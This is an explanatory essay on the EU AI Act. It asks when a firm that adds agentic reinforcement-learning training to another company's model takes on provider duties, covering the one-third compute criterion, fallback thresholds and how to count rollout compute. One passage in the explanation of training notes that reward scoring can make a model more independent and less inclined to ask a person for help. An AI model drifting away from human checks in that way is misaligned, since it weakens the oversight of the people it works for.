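# When Adding Agentic Training to Someone Else's AI Model Creates Duties Under the EU AI Act

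## Background: training other companies' models, and how the AI Act divides responsibility

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Its Chapter V places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A company that builds such a model from scratch and offers it in the EU clearly has these duties. The Act has no rule on when a company takes on duties of its own by training someone else's model further to work through long tasks by itself and selling the result. The current answer comes from the *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets Chapter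 V.

### How a model learns

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text, split into word fragments called tokens, and gives a probability for each token that might come next. Its parameters, or weights, determine how it computes these probabilities. They are billions of numbers that start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time.

Pre-training comes first and has usually taken most of the computation. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason. Engineers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. The total is roughly proportional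 to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. The European Commission gives 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In its simplest form, the developer supplies requests paired with good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. This works well for teaching tone, format or a profession's vocabulary, but less well for long tasks, because somebody has to write out a good solution first and each example shows only one way to do the task.

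In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without being shown a worked solution, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to a high score more likely. This suits work where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, such as mathematics problems with a known result or code that has to pass tests. Agentic reinforcement learning applies the same method to a model that uses tools over many steps and is rewarded for the outcome.

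### One agentic training step

Suppose a firm wants a model that fixes software bugs. The firm starts with a task, which consists of a bug report and a copy of the buggy program. It puts the program into an environment, in this case an isolated computer with a command line and a set of tests. The firm can reset this environment to the same state before each attempt.

The model then works through tool calls. It writes a command in an agreed format, perhaps to open a file or run the tests, and ordinary software runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. The model reads the output and writes its next command. This can continue for dozens or hundreds of turns, until the model signals that the job is finished or reaches a limit. The complete record of one attempt is called a rollout.

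The firm then runs tests that the model has not seen and gives the rollout a reward of 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. In this simple set-up, the firm does not grade the steps in between.

The training software then uses those scores to update the model's parameters. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the same bug and two succeed, for an average reward of 0.25. In one common family of methods, each rollout gets a weight equal to its reward minus that average, which is +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. The software changes the parameters so that the tokens the model wrote in the successful rollouts become more probable in those circumstances, and the tokens it wrote in the failed ones become less probable. Text returned by the tools gets no weight because the model did not write it. The firm then repeats the process with a new batch of tasks, often thousands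 of times.

This training produces habits that no one specified. A model that reruns the tests after each edit, or tries another approach after an error, succeeds more often, and the update strengthens whatever succeeded. A model that stops to ask a person for help may run out of turns. The scoring can therefore make a model more independent even if no one at the firm set that as a goal. Much of the computation goes into generating the rollouts and only part of it into adjusting the parameters, which matters when a legal test depends on counting FLOP.

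### Why firms start from someone else's model

Starting from another company's model saves money, because the original developer has already paid for pre-training. Reinforcement learning also needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and pre-training gives it that ability. If all eight attempts in the example fail, every attempt gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

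Unlike the original developer, the firm adding the agentic training usually has realistic tasks from its own trade, the tools its customers use, and a reliable way to check the work. Holding the weights also lets the firm decide where the model runs, what it costs to run, and when it changes.

A company can get another company's model in several ways. It can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are available to anyone, though such a model is not necessarily open-source in the Act's sense. The European Commission excludes, for example, models whose licences allow only research use or require a further licence once a product exceeds a certain number of users. A company can also license the weights privately, or pay to train the model through the original developer's programming interface (API). With API training, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and it is debatable which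 company is modifying the model. The Commission decides this case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The Act regulates models and systems separately. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as content or decisions. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different systems. Unlike the definition of a system, this definition does not mention autonomy.

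Because breadth is hard to measure, the European Commission's indicative criterion is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to qualify even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the threshold can still qualify if its abilities are unusually broad.

The boundary between a model and a system is less settled than the two definitions suggest. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It counts 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, against 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and finds that regulators often define only a subtype, such as the general-purpose model, without defining "model" itself. It proposes that a model consists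 of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

That proposal has no legal force, but it gives a clear way to classify the changes in the software-repair example. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters, so it changes the model. The firm's instructions for the agent, the list of tools, the permissions and the time limit are all part of the system. A firm can make a product more autonomous by changing the model or the system, and often changes both. If it only gives the model more tools and more time, it has not modified the model, however differently the product behaves.

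Three roles follow from this division, and one company can hold more than one of them.

The **provider** of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. It doesn't matter where the provider is located. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission interprets this broadly to include uploading the weights to a public repository, offering an API, building the model into an app, or using it internally for a process essential to a service for others. A developer that uploads its model to a repository hosted by another company is still the provider.

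A **downstream modifier** is a company that changes a general-purpose model and is neither the original provider nor acting on its behalf. Under the Commission's interpretation, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

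A **system provider** places an AI system on the market, such as an app or agent product built on a model. It is responsible for the system, while the model's provider normally remains responsible for the model. But if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU counts as the model's provider, even if it did no training.

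The firm in the example is a downstream modifier because it changed the weights, and it becomes a system provider once it sells the repair agent. Whether it is also a model provider depends on the size of the change. This question would not arise if the original developer did the same training, because the European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of one lifecycle. The Commission expects the provider to keep the documentation up to date throughout. The same agentic training may therefore require the original developer to update its documentation but leave an outside firm with no duties as a model provider.

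### What a provider owes

Article 53(1) gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties, with an exemption from the first two for some open-source releases:

- **Technical documentation:** keep a current record of how the model was built, trained and tested, and give it to the AI Office on request.
- **Information for system providers:** explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that want to build on it.
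- **Copyright policy:** have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' reservations of their rights.
- **Public training summary:** publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The four duties serve different audiences. Providers can keep the technical documentation on file until the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them, asks for it. The Commission says in its published answers to common questions that they must supply the information for system builders proactively. Only the training summary has to be public, and because it covers the training content, a reader could learn what kind of data went into a model and still have little idea how long the model will now work unsupervised.

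A systemic-risk model is a general-purpose model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or one that the Commission designates as equivalent in capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. It requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

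### The force of the Guidelines, and the dates

The European Commission published the Guidelines on 18 July 2025. They do not bind companies or courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company may read Chapter V differently from the Commission and defend that reading.

In practice, few modifiers will want to depart from the Guidelines, because the Commission alone enforces Chapter V and has committed to basing its enforcement on their interpretation. It promises a collaborative, staged and proportionate approach, but it can impose fines and can judge each case on its facts. It can also amend or withdraw the Guidelines as technology and the market change, so a modifier can rely on them to predict enforcement this year, but less so over the life of a product it plans to sell for a decade.

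The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement the following day. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A modifier may not get that extra time. If it becomes the provider of a modified model that it first releases in 2026, the natural reading is that its own release date counts, even if the original model dates from 2024.

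The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. The amending regulation, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the definition of a provider. In Chapter V, it changed only one paragraph, on codes of practice. Early enforcement has centred on the largest developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a November report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Both companies train their own models from scratch.

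The software-repair firm is much less visible. It downloaded a model, trained it for some weeks and now sells an agent that edits code and runs commands for hours without supervision. The original developer's documentation describes the model as it was before the firm trained it, and the developer may not know that the firm exists. Does a third party have to tell anyone when it makes a released model more agentic?

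## The test for becoming a provider

No article of the AI Act fixes how much a company must change a model before duties begin. Two of the Act's recitals come closest to an answer. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles, and they help courts interpret the articles but create no duties by themselves. Under recital 97, general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Under recital 109, a company that modifies a model has duties only for its modification, which it can meet by, for example, adding information about the change and the new training data to the existing documentation.

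The definition of a provider as someone who "develops" a model and places it on the market doesn't settle the question either. On a broad reading, a start-up that adjusts a few weights and uploads the result has developed a new model. On a narrow reading, only the company that ran the pre-training has developed a model, and recital 109 would have very little to apply to. The European Commission takes a position between the two in paragraphs 60 to 67 of the Guidelines.

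### What counts as a significant change

The Commission considers some modifications too small to make the modifier a provider. It borrows the idea from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, under which important changes to a product "aiming to modify its original performance, purpose or type" can turn it into a new product. Agentic training fits that description rather well. The software-repair firm wants to turn a model that suggests code on request into one that finds and fixes bugs by itself, which would change its performance and arguably its purpose.

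Under paragraph 62, a modifier becomes a provider only if it causes a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk. The change need only be in one of these. For example, the repair model may handle no more kinds of task than before, or even fewer, and still be far more capable at long tasks.

The list does not include autonomy, so greater autonomy counts only if it amounts to a new capability or a change in systemic risk. That condition should not be hard to meet, because finishing a two-hour job without help is a capability in the ordinary sense. The European Commission's answers on its AI Act Service Desk also list a model's autonomy and tool use among the factors that can determine whether the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model.

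"Significant" is harder to apply, because the Guidelines offer no benchmark score, percentage or reference task for measuring the change. Freshfields, a law firm, suggests two possible signs: the technical and organisational effort that went into the modification, and whether it changed the technical specifications in the model's documentation. However, a company can put in a lot of effort and change the model very little. The documentation at least gives the company specifications to compare with those of its own model, though it may not say how long the original could work unsupervised.

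### The one-third criterion

Under paragraph 63, an "indicative criterion" of provider status is that the training compute used for the modification exceeds a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model took 6×10^24 FLOP to train, the modifier meets this criterion after using more than 2×10^24 FLOP. Deciding which operations to count in each figure is a separate problem, and a difficult one for reinforcement learning.

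The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly, and it gives a reason for each group of resulting duties. The modifier must document the change because it may matter to the Commission, national authorities and companies building on the model. The modifier must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because so much training probably used a lot of data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the systemic-risk duties apply because its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how the modification would change the risk.

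The argument about data is the weakest of these for agentic training, because in reinforcement learning the model generates most of its training text as rollouts, and the firm may supply only a few thousand tasks. The argument about foresight is stronger, because a developer that tested its model as a chatbot has no particular reason to know how it behaves after another firm has rewarded it for finishing long jobs on a live computer.

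The threshold is relative because the same training costs more on a larger model. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), which set out the draft approach, gives the usual approximation for large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters active in each pass through the model, and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose two original models were each trained on 15 trillion tokens, one with 2 billion parameters and the other with 50 billion. Their training took 1.8×10^23 and 4.5×10^24 FLOP, so the limits for a modifier are 6×10^22 and 1.5×10^24. In both cases, a modifier doing ordinary further training reaches the limit after 5 trillion tokens. If the limit were 6×10^22 for everyone, a modifier of the larger model would reach it after only 200 billion tokens.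 The Commission wanted to treat models equally whatever their size, and in particular to avoid discouraging companies from modifying small ones.

For ordinary further training, then, the criterion comes to a third as many tokens again as the original developer used. That is a great deal of training, and the Commission accepts in paragraph 67 that few modifications currently meet it. It calls the criterion primarily forward-looking and expects more modifiers to become providers as they spend more compute. (Paragraph 67 cites paragraph 60 for the criterion, which is in fact in paragraph 63. Several cross-references in the text of July 2025 are off in this way.)

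### How much room "indicative" leaves

The same phrase occurs earlier in the Guidelines, in the test for whether a model is general-purpose. Under paragraph 20, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP can exceptionally fall outside that category, and a model trained with less can exceptionally fall within it. The paragraphs on modifiers don't mention exceptions, and since the Commission wrote them out in paragraph 20, it could have left them out here deliberately. But it would be odd for the phrase to work differently in two sections of the same document, and the Commission commits in paragraph 9 to case-by-case assessment throughout.

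A firm can probably make a large modification without becoming a provider. Suppose it spends 40% of the original compute on reinforcement learning and the training fails, leaving a model that scores much as it did before. Although the compute used indicates a significant change, the firm would have a good argument that it is not a provider if it tested the model before and after and can show that generality, capabilities and systemic risk stayed roughly the same. The Guidelines set out no procedure for making this argument to the Commission. A firm would also find the argument awkward to make if it markets its agent as a great advance on the original.

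The opposite case matters more for agentic training. A firm might use 2% of the original compute and end up with a model that can do things the original could not. Paragraph 62 makes a significant change a condition of provider status, and this modification meets that condition. The Commission also describes compute as "an" indicative criterion, which leaves room for others. The law firm Orrick reads the text the same way in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), which says that training compute is not the only criterion that could trigger a sufficiently significant change.

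That reading has two difficulties. First, paragraph 62 is worded "only if", which makes a significant change necessary for provider status but not necessarily sufficient. Second, the European Commission states the rule much more rigidly in its FAQ on the Guidelines, where modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Under that wording, the firm at 2% is not a provider, whatever its model can now do. The Service Desk answers, however, treat significant change as the test and the one-third threshold as an indication of it. The Commission's summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentions only "significant modifications" as opposed to minor changes.

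Commentators have split in the same way. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* presents the one-third threshold as a criterion that helps to apply the test. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* says a modifier above a third "will generally be considered" the provider, and DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge says a significant change will "generally be presumed" at that point. Both firms still start from the test of significant change, but their wording makes it harder for a modifier above the threshold to argue that it is not a provider. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* goes further and reports that modifiers come under the rules only above a third. It quotes a Commission spokesperson explaining that companies making a small modification "should not be unduly burdened".

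The Guidelines deserve more weight than the FAQ, because the FAQ exists to explain them and its answer on their legal force ends with a promise of case-by-case assessment. A firm above the one-third threshold should therefore plan to comply unless its tests show that the model changed very little. A firm well below the threshold can reasonably expect the Commission to leave it alone, since the Commission has publicly said so. This is not guaranteed, however, and the risk is greatest when a short training run produces a large jump in ability, which is the aim of agentic training.

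### When nobody outside knows the original compute

A modifier can only apply the criterion if it has a figure for the original model's training compute. Paragraph 64 sets fallback thresholds for cases where the modifier can neither be expected to know this figure, for example because the original provider never communicated it, nor estimate it. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 FLOP (3.3×10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (3.3×10^22) if it is not.

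A modifier's limit can be far lower if it does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. Suppose the original model is not a systemic-risk model and was trained with 7×10^24 FLOP, roughly what a model with 70 billion parameters needs for 17 trillion tokens. A modifier that knows this figure has a limit of 2.3×10^24 FLOP. One that does not know it and cannot estimate it has a limit of 3.3×10^22 FLOP, which is 70 times lower. If a firm uses 10^23 FLOP for agentic training, that is 1.4% of the original compute and well below the first limit, but three times the second.

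This problem grows as the original model's training compute approaches 10^25 FLOP, up to a factor of 100. It is also most serious for large open-weight models whose developers publish little about their training, which are the models that firms would choose as a base for agents. The Act's documentation duties do not solve it. As the European Commission describes them, providers include the figure for computational resources in the technical documentation for the AI Office, but it is not on the list of information they must give to system builders.

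Most modifiers benefit from the second condition. Anyone who has downloaded a model can count its parameters, and many developers announce at least an approximate number of training tokens, so the formula above gives a usable estimate. A firm should make that estimate before training and keep a record of the calculation. Firms have an incentive to estimate high, because a higher estimate raises their limit, and the Commission may well ask to see the calculation.

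A modifier also has to know which fallback applies, and the two differ by a factor of 100. The choice depends on whether the original model has systemic risk, and the usual test for that is whether its compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. A firm that cannot estimate the original's compute may therefore be unable to tell which fallback to use, unless the developer or the Commission has made the model's classification public.

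### From the April 2025 draft to the current text

The fallback is left over from the Commission's first proposal, which the AI Office opened for consultation on 22 April 2025. That draft set fixed thresholds for every modifier, whatever model they started from. It set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^22 FLOP and would have presumed that anyone who used more than a third of that, roughly 3×10^21 FLOP, to modify a model was the provider of the modified model. For the additional duties on systemic-risk models, the modifier's threshold was roughly 3×10^24 FLOP if the original model already belonged to that class.

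The draft described the lower figure as a third of "the training compute threshold for the original model". That is easy to misread as a third of the original model's compute, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions, does so and concludes that the same threshold applies in both. The difference is in fact large:

| Compute of the original model (FLOP) | April 2025 draft | Final text, compute known | Final text, compute unknown |
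|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10^23 | 3×10^21 | 1×10^23 | 3.3×10^22 |
| 7×10^24 | 3×10^21 | 2.3×10^24 | 3.3×10^22 |
| 3×10^26, systemic-risk model | 3×10^21 for the basic duties, 3×10^24 for the additional ones | 1×10^26 for both | 3.3×10^24 for both |

For the original model trained with 7×10^24 FLOP, the final limit is about 700 times higher than the draft limit. Under the draft, a firm could have become a provider through a serious agentic training run on a large model using a small fraction of a percent of the original compute. The Commission favoured modifiers by making the limit relative to the original model's compute and by raising the threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. It explained in a footnote that the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and research non-profits and did not represent the models the Act should cover.

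The legal wording also softened. Under the draft, a firm above the threshold "should be presumed" to be a provider, whereas the final text uses an indicative criterion. A presumption normally requires the company to prove the contrary, while an indicative criterion is evidence the Commission considers in reaching its own conclusion about the change. Law firms that describe the test as a presumption are closer to the draft than to the final text.

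Two other rules in the draft were dropped. The first applied similar thresholds to a developer's modifications of its own model, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* pointed out at the time. The final text treats all of that work as part of one model's lifecycle. The second covered a firm that modified a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and whose own compute brought the total above that figure. The firm would have been presumed to be the provider of a systemic-risk model if it knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original model's compute. The final paragraphs on modifiers contain no equivalent rule.

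The July 2025 text of the Guidelines is the one to work from, although Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. Neither looks like the date of a revision. The European Commission's download page dates the Guidelines to 18 July 2025 and lists no later version. The July 2026 date is exactly one year after the original publication and fell on a Saturday, so the year is probably a mistake. The April date may be when somebody updated a web page. Mayer Brown also describes no change of substance and reports the same threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

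### Whose modification it is

It is usually obvious who has modified a model when the weights were downloaded. It is much less clear when a customer pays to train a model through the original developer's API, because the customer decides what to train for but the training runs on the developer's machines.

The European Commission mentions in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor. The customer usually has no such control. It can use the trained model but cannot copy it, inspect it or keep it running after the developer withdraws it. This suggests that the developer is modifying the model, in which case the developer has to update its own documentation. If the customer receives the trained weights at the end of the service, the customer appears to be the modifier.

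Control of the weights is a sensible factor, but it is a poor fit for agentic training. The customer writes the tasks, builds the environment and decides what earns a reward, and these determine what the model becomes. The developer holds the weights but may see little more than scores. If the duty falls on the developer, it has to document a change that only its customer fully understands. The footnote says "may", so an assessment could also take the customer's role into account, and a contract that settles who documents what would prevent a dispute.

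A company can be a provider by having a model developed for it, so a firm that hires a contractor to do the agentic training is still the downstream modifier, even if the contractor runs every computation. If the same contractor does the same training for the original developer, there is no downstream modifier. The European Commission considers under whose authority the training takes place. The company that trains the model may not be the one in charge contractually, economically or technically, and contractual relations are among the factors the Commission can consider. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but can be the consortium itself.

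A modifier has no duties under Chapter V if the modified model is no longer general-purpose, because those duties apply to general-purpose models. The AI Office's draft stated this exception, and although the final list of examples omits it, the same result follows from the definition. A firm could try to argue that its agent only repairs software, but the drafting history weakens that argument. The draft gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might fall outside the definition. The final text dropped that example and added a footnote under which text includes code. A model that started out general and can still hold a conversation, write an essay and translate does not become narrow just because its owner sells it for one job.

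### Several modifications in a row

The paragraphs on modifiers contain no rule for cases where several companies modify the same model in turn. This happens with open-weight models. For example, one company adds agentic training, a second downloads the result and trains it for legal work, and a third adapts that model for its own customers.

Suppose three companies train a model in turn, each using 30% of the compute that the original developer used. Together they add 90%, but none of them meets the criterion because none exceeds a third. The total they can add this way depends partly on what "the original model" means for the second company. If it means the model that the second company downloaded, its compute arguably includes the first company's training, and the limit rises at each step. Three companies that each stay just under a third of the running total would leave a model with almost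 (4/3)³, or about 2.4, times its initial training compute. They would have added more compute than the original developer used without any of them meeting the criterion.

One could avoid this by adding all the modifications together and holding the last company responsible. That fits the purpose of the test, since someone building on the final model cares about the total change since the last proper documentation, but it fits badly with the rest of the scheme. Paragraph 63 counts the compute used for "the modification", and recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to its own modification, so the last company would become a provider because of training that it did not do and need not document. On the current text, the better view is that each company counts only its own compute. If the final model is very different from the first, the Commission would have to fall back on the test of significant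 change, and even then each company's own modification would have to be significant.

The case for adding up compute across training rounds is much stronger when one company trains the same model repeatedly. A firm that runs a new round of reinforcement learning every month, using 3% of the original compute each time, has used 36% after a year. The Guidelines treat everything an original provider does after pre-training as continuous work on one model, and there is no obvious reason to divide a modifier's work more finely, although on a literal reading each round might be a separate modification. Counting rounds separately would also let a company avoid the rule by briefly pausing its training. Firms that train continuously should keep a running total from the first update, and should expect to become providers partway through a product's life if the total passes a third of the original compute.

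### Placing the modified model on the market

Training alone never makes a company a provider. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company can use well over a third of the original model's training compute and have no duties as a provider of an ordinary general-purpose model while it is still experimenting. Those duties begin when it places the modified model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity.

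The software-repair firm places its model on the market as soon as it sells its agent in the EU. It does not need to publish the weights or offer the model separately, because under recital 97 a provider that builds its own model into its own system, and makes that system available, also places the model on the market. Copying the model onto a customer's own computers or making it available through a cloud service counts too.

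Under recital 97, the duties do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if the use does not affect people's rights. The European Commission lists internal use as a form of placing on the market if either condition fails. The duties do not apply to a firm whose agent tidies up old scripts on the office network. If the agent maintains the software through which the firm serves paying customers, the process is probably essential to the service, and if the agent sorts job applications, it affects the applicants' rights.

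A company could contest this interpretation. Article 3(10) defines making available as "supply" for distribution or use on the market, and it is a stretch to say that a firm supplies a model to itself. But the recital would make little sense if internal use never counted, and the Commission's position seems firm. According to the Service Desk, internal use is a placing on the market "at least" in the two situations above, so other situations may also count. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies against assuming that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. This matters particularly for agents, because a firm may well use a capable one in its own operations before selling it. Employers that only buy licences for a model already on the EU market are not affected, since they are not its providers.

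### When the original developer has excluded the EU

A company can also become a provider while doing little or no training of the model. Paragraphs 58 and 59 cover the case where the original developer first makes its model available outside the EU to another company, which builds it into a system and sells the system in the EU. The model then counts as placed on the EU market together with the system. The original developer is normally the model's provider, even though it sold nothing in the EU itself.

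A company that sells an AI system in the EU is the provider of the underlying model if the model's developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover both distribution and use of the model, including its integration into systems intended for the EU. No compute threshold applies, so a firm that adds a light round of agentic training to such a model, or only writes instructions for it and connects some tools, is in the same position as one that retrains it extensively.

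The company may also have more to document than an ordinary modifier. Recital 109 limits duties when a company modifies a model, but here the company is the provider of the whole model, and nothing in these paragraphs limits its duties to the part it changed. It would have to describe the original training and summarise the original training content, and it probably lacks the information to do either. The developer may also be able to sue it for breach of the licence. For most firms, this makes an EU-excluded model a poor choice for a product they plan to sell in Europe.

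The rule is hardest to apply to open-weight models. Uploading a model for direct download on the EU market counts as placing it there, and a public repository is normally open to users everywhere. If the licence forbids use in the EU but people there can still download the files, the developer may have placed the model on the EU market despite the licence. In that case the developer is the provider, and the repair firm has only the one-third criterion to worry about. Alternatively, the licence may have kept the model off the EU market, in which case the firm becomes the provider of the entire model with its first EU sale. The Guidelines require a clear and unequivocal exclusion but don't otherwise settle which reading is correct, so a firm should read the licence before it plans the training.

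## Counting the compute of agentic reinforcement learning

To apply the one-third criterion, the software-repair firm has to work out how much compute its own training used. This would be easy if it trained on a fixed set of written examples. In reinforcement learning, however, the firm may train on only some of the rollouts and discard the rest, so it first has to decide which parts of the run count as training.

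A few years ago the counting method made little difference. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at usually about 1% of pre-training compute, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew, apart from one small robotics model. They noted that there was no standard method for measuring training compute, but did not think the details critical because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. They also recommended leaving fine-tuning and other later training out of the count. That is reasonable for a fixed threshold that the largest models soon pass by a wide margin. But the one-third criterion compares the compute of two runs, so a method that doubles one figure can change the result.

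### Two definitions of training compute

The European Commission defines training compute in an annex to the Guidelines. (Paragraph 63 sends the reader to paragraph 115 for the definition, which is in fact in paragraph 118.) There are two definitions, and the class of the model determines which one applies:

- **Ordinary general-purpose models:** the total compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model".
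- **Systemic-risk models:** the cumulative compute used to train the model. This definition also applies when a company is working out whether its model belongs to this class.

The cumulative figure covers much more, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, which Recital 111 of the Act gives as examples. The Commission's general rule, in paragraph 119, is that providers should account for all compute that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

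The Commission doesn't explain which definition governs a modification. The sensible approach is to choose the definition that applies to the original model's class and use it to count both the original's compute and the modification's, since a ratio of two differently defined quantities would mean very little. Under this approach, a firm that starts from an ordinary model uses the narrow definition for the one-third criterion. It should also keep a cumulative count in case its training takes the model past 10^25 FLOP.

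### The parts of an agentic run

The compute for the update counts under both definitions, including the compute used to process the tool output in each rollout. That output gets no weight in the update, but the training software still has to run it through the model because everything the model wrote afterwards depends on it.

In paragraph 122, the Commission lists compute that providers need not count towards the cumulative figure, including several other parts of a run. Strictly, the list does not apply to the narrow definition. But it would be odd for compute excluded from the wide definition to count under the narrow one, and most of the items would fall outside the narrow one anyway.

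The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models and value functions, but does not mention the compute used to run them. A reward model scores rollouts when no automatic test can, and a value function predicts partway through a rollout how well it will end. Running a reward model can take a lot of compute if it is as big as the repair model and reads every rollout. This compute probably counts towards the cumulative figure under the general rule in paragraph 119, because the reward model's scores steer the training.

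Purely diagnostic evaluations are also on the list of exclusions, so the firm can leave out a test it runs every night to check how the model is doing. If it uses the scores to choose which of twenty saved versions to release, the test has arguably helped make the released model more capable, and the exclusion is less certain. Runs of the test suite that produce rewards are not excluded, because they are part of the training.

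Compute used in failed experiments doesn't count if the experiments contributed only lessons for the people running them. If the firm's first run goes wrong after a week and the firm starts again from the downloaded weights, it can ignore that week's compute. If it restarts from a version saved after four days, the compute from those four days counts because that training is part of the final model. If it reuses the failed run's rollouts as training examples, the compute that generated them counts towards the cumulative figure.

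Many firms train a model to imitate rollouts from a stronger model before they begin reinforcement learning. For the cumulative figure, the firm counts the compute that generated those rollouts but not the compute that trained the stronger model. It can also leave out the compute that generated the rollouts if they are publicly accessible. The Commission made this exception because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text, but that reason hardly applies to a firm that generated the data itself. Still, the wording of paragraph 122 would let a firm lower its cumulative figure by publishing its rollouts.

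Firms also sometimes train several copies of a model on different tasks and then average their weights. The cumulative figure includes the compute used to train every copy in the average.

The machines that run the environment, which compile programs, open files and run tests, are the only part that appears in neither list. The general rule might cover this work, but most of it involves whole numbers and text, so it adds very little to a count of floating-point operations. The exception is an environment that contains another language model, such as one that plays a customer reporting a bug. That model's output becomes part of the rollouts, so the firm should include the compute used to generate it in the cumulative figure.

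| Part of the run | Narrow definition | Cumulative definition |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the parameters | Counts | Counts |
| Generating rollouts that the firm trains on | Unclear | Counts |
| Generating rollouts that the firm discards | Unclear, probably not | Counts |
| Running a reward model | Unclear | Probably counts |
| Training a reward model or value function | Does not count | Does not count |
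| Purely diagnostic evaluations | Do not count | Do not count |
| Failed experiments | Do not count | Do not count, unless weights or data carry over |
| Ordinary software in the environment | Probably does not count | Unclear, but close to zero FLOP |

Some proposals go much further. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for example, counts every computation whose result could have changed the model's output, including data preparation, and calls this the "compute causal graph". On that definition, the discarded rollouts, the environment's software, and any evaluation that led the firm to pick one version over another would all count. The definition would be hard to apply because the firm would have to trace and measure work on machines whose computation nobody normally measures in FLOP.

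### Whether generating rollouts counts

Under paragraph 120, if a company trains its model on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, its cumulative figure must include the forward passes that generated the data, even data it discarded. A forward pass is one run of the model over its input. In the European Commission's example, a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those 10. Rollouts fit this description well because they are text that a model generated and then trained on.

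Before the Guidelines appeared, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) observed in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the Act's threshold does not count inference compute, which is the compute spent on running a model. Paragraph 120 of the Guidelines now counts the inference compute that produces training data.

The narrow definition has no such rule, and the Guidelines never mention rollouts. The Commission does mention reward models and value functions, so it evidently had reinforcement learning in mind when it wrote the annex, but it did not specify whether generating a rollout contributes "directly" to a parameter update.

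The best argument that the narrow definition excludes generating the training data is its contrast with the cumulative definition. Paragraph 120 deals with generated data only for the cumulative figure, and very little would separate the two definitions if the narrow one covered it too. The Commission's reasons for the one-third criterion also support this reading, because paragraph 66 describes a modification as training on some amount of additional data and ties compute to the number of training examples. Generation and updating are also separate in practice, since one group of machines often generates the rollouts and another computes the updates, much as one team might collect documents and another train on them.

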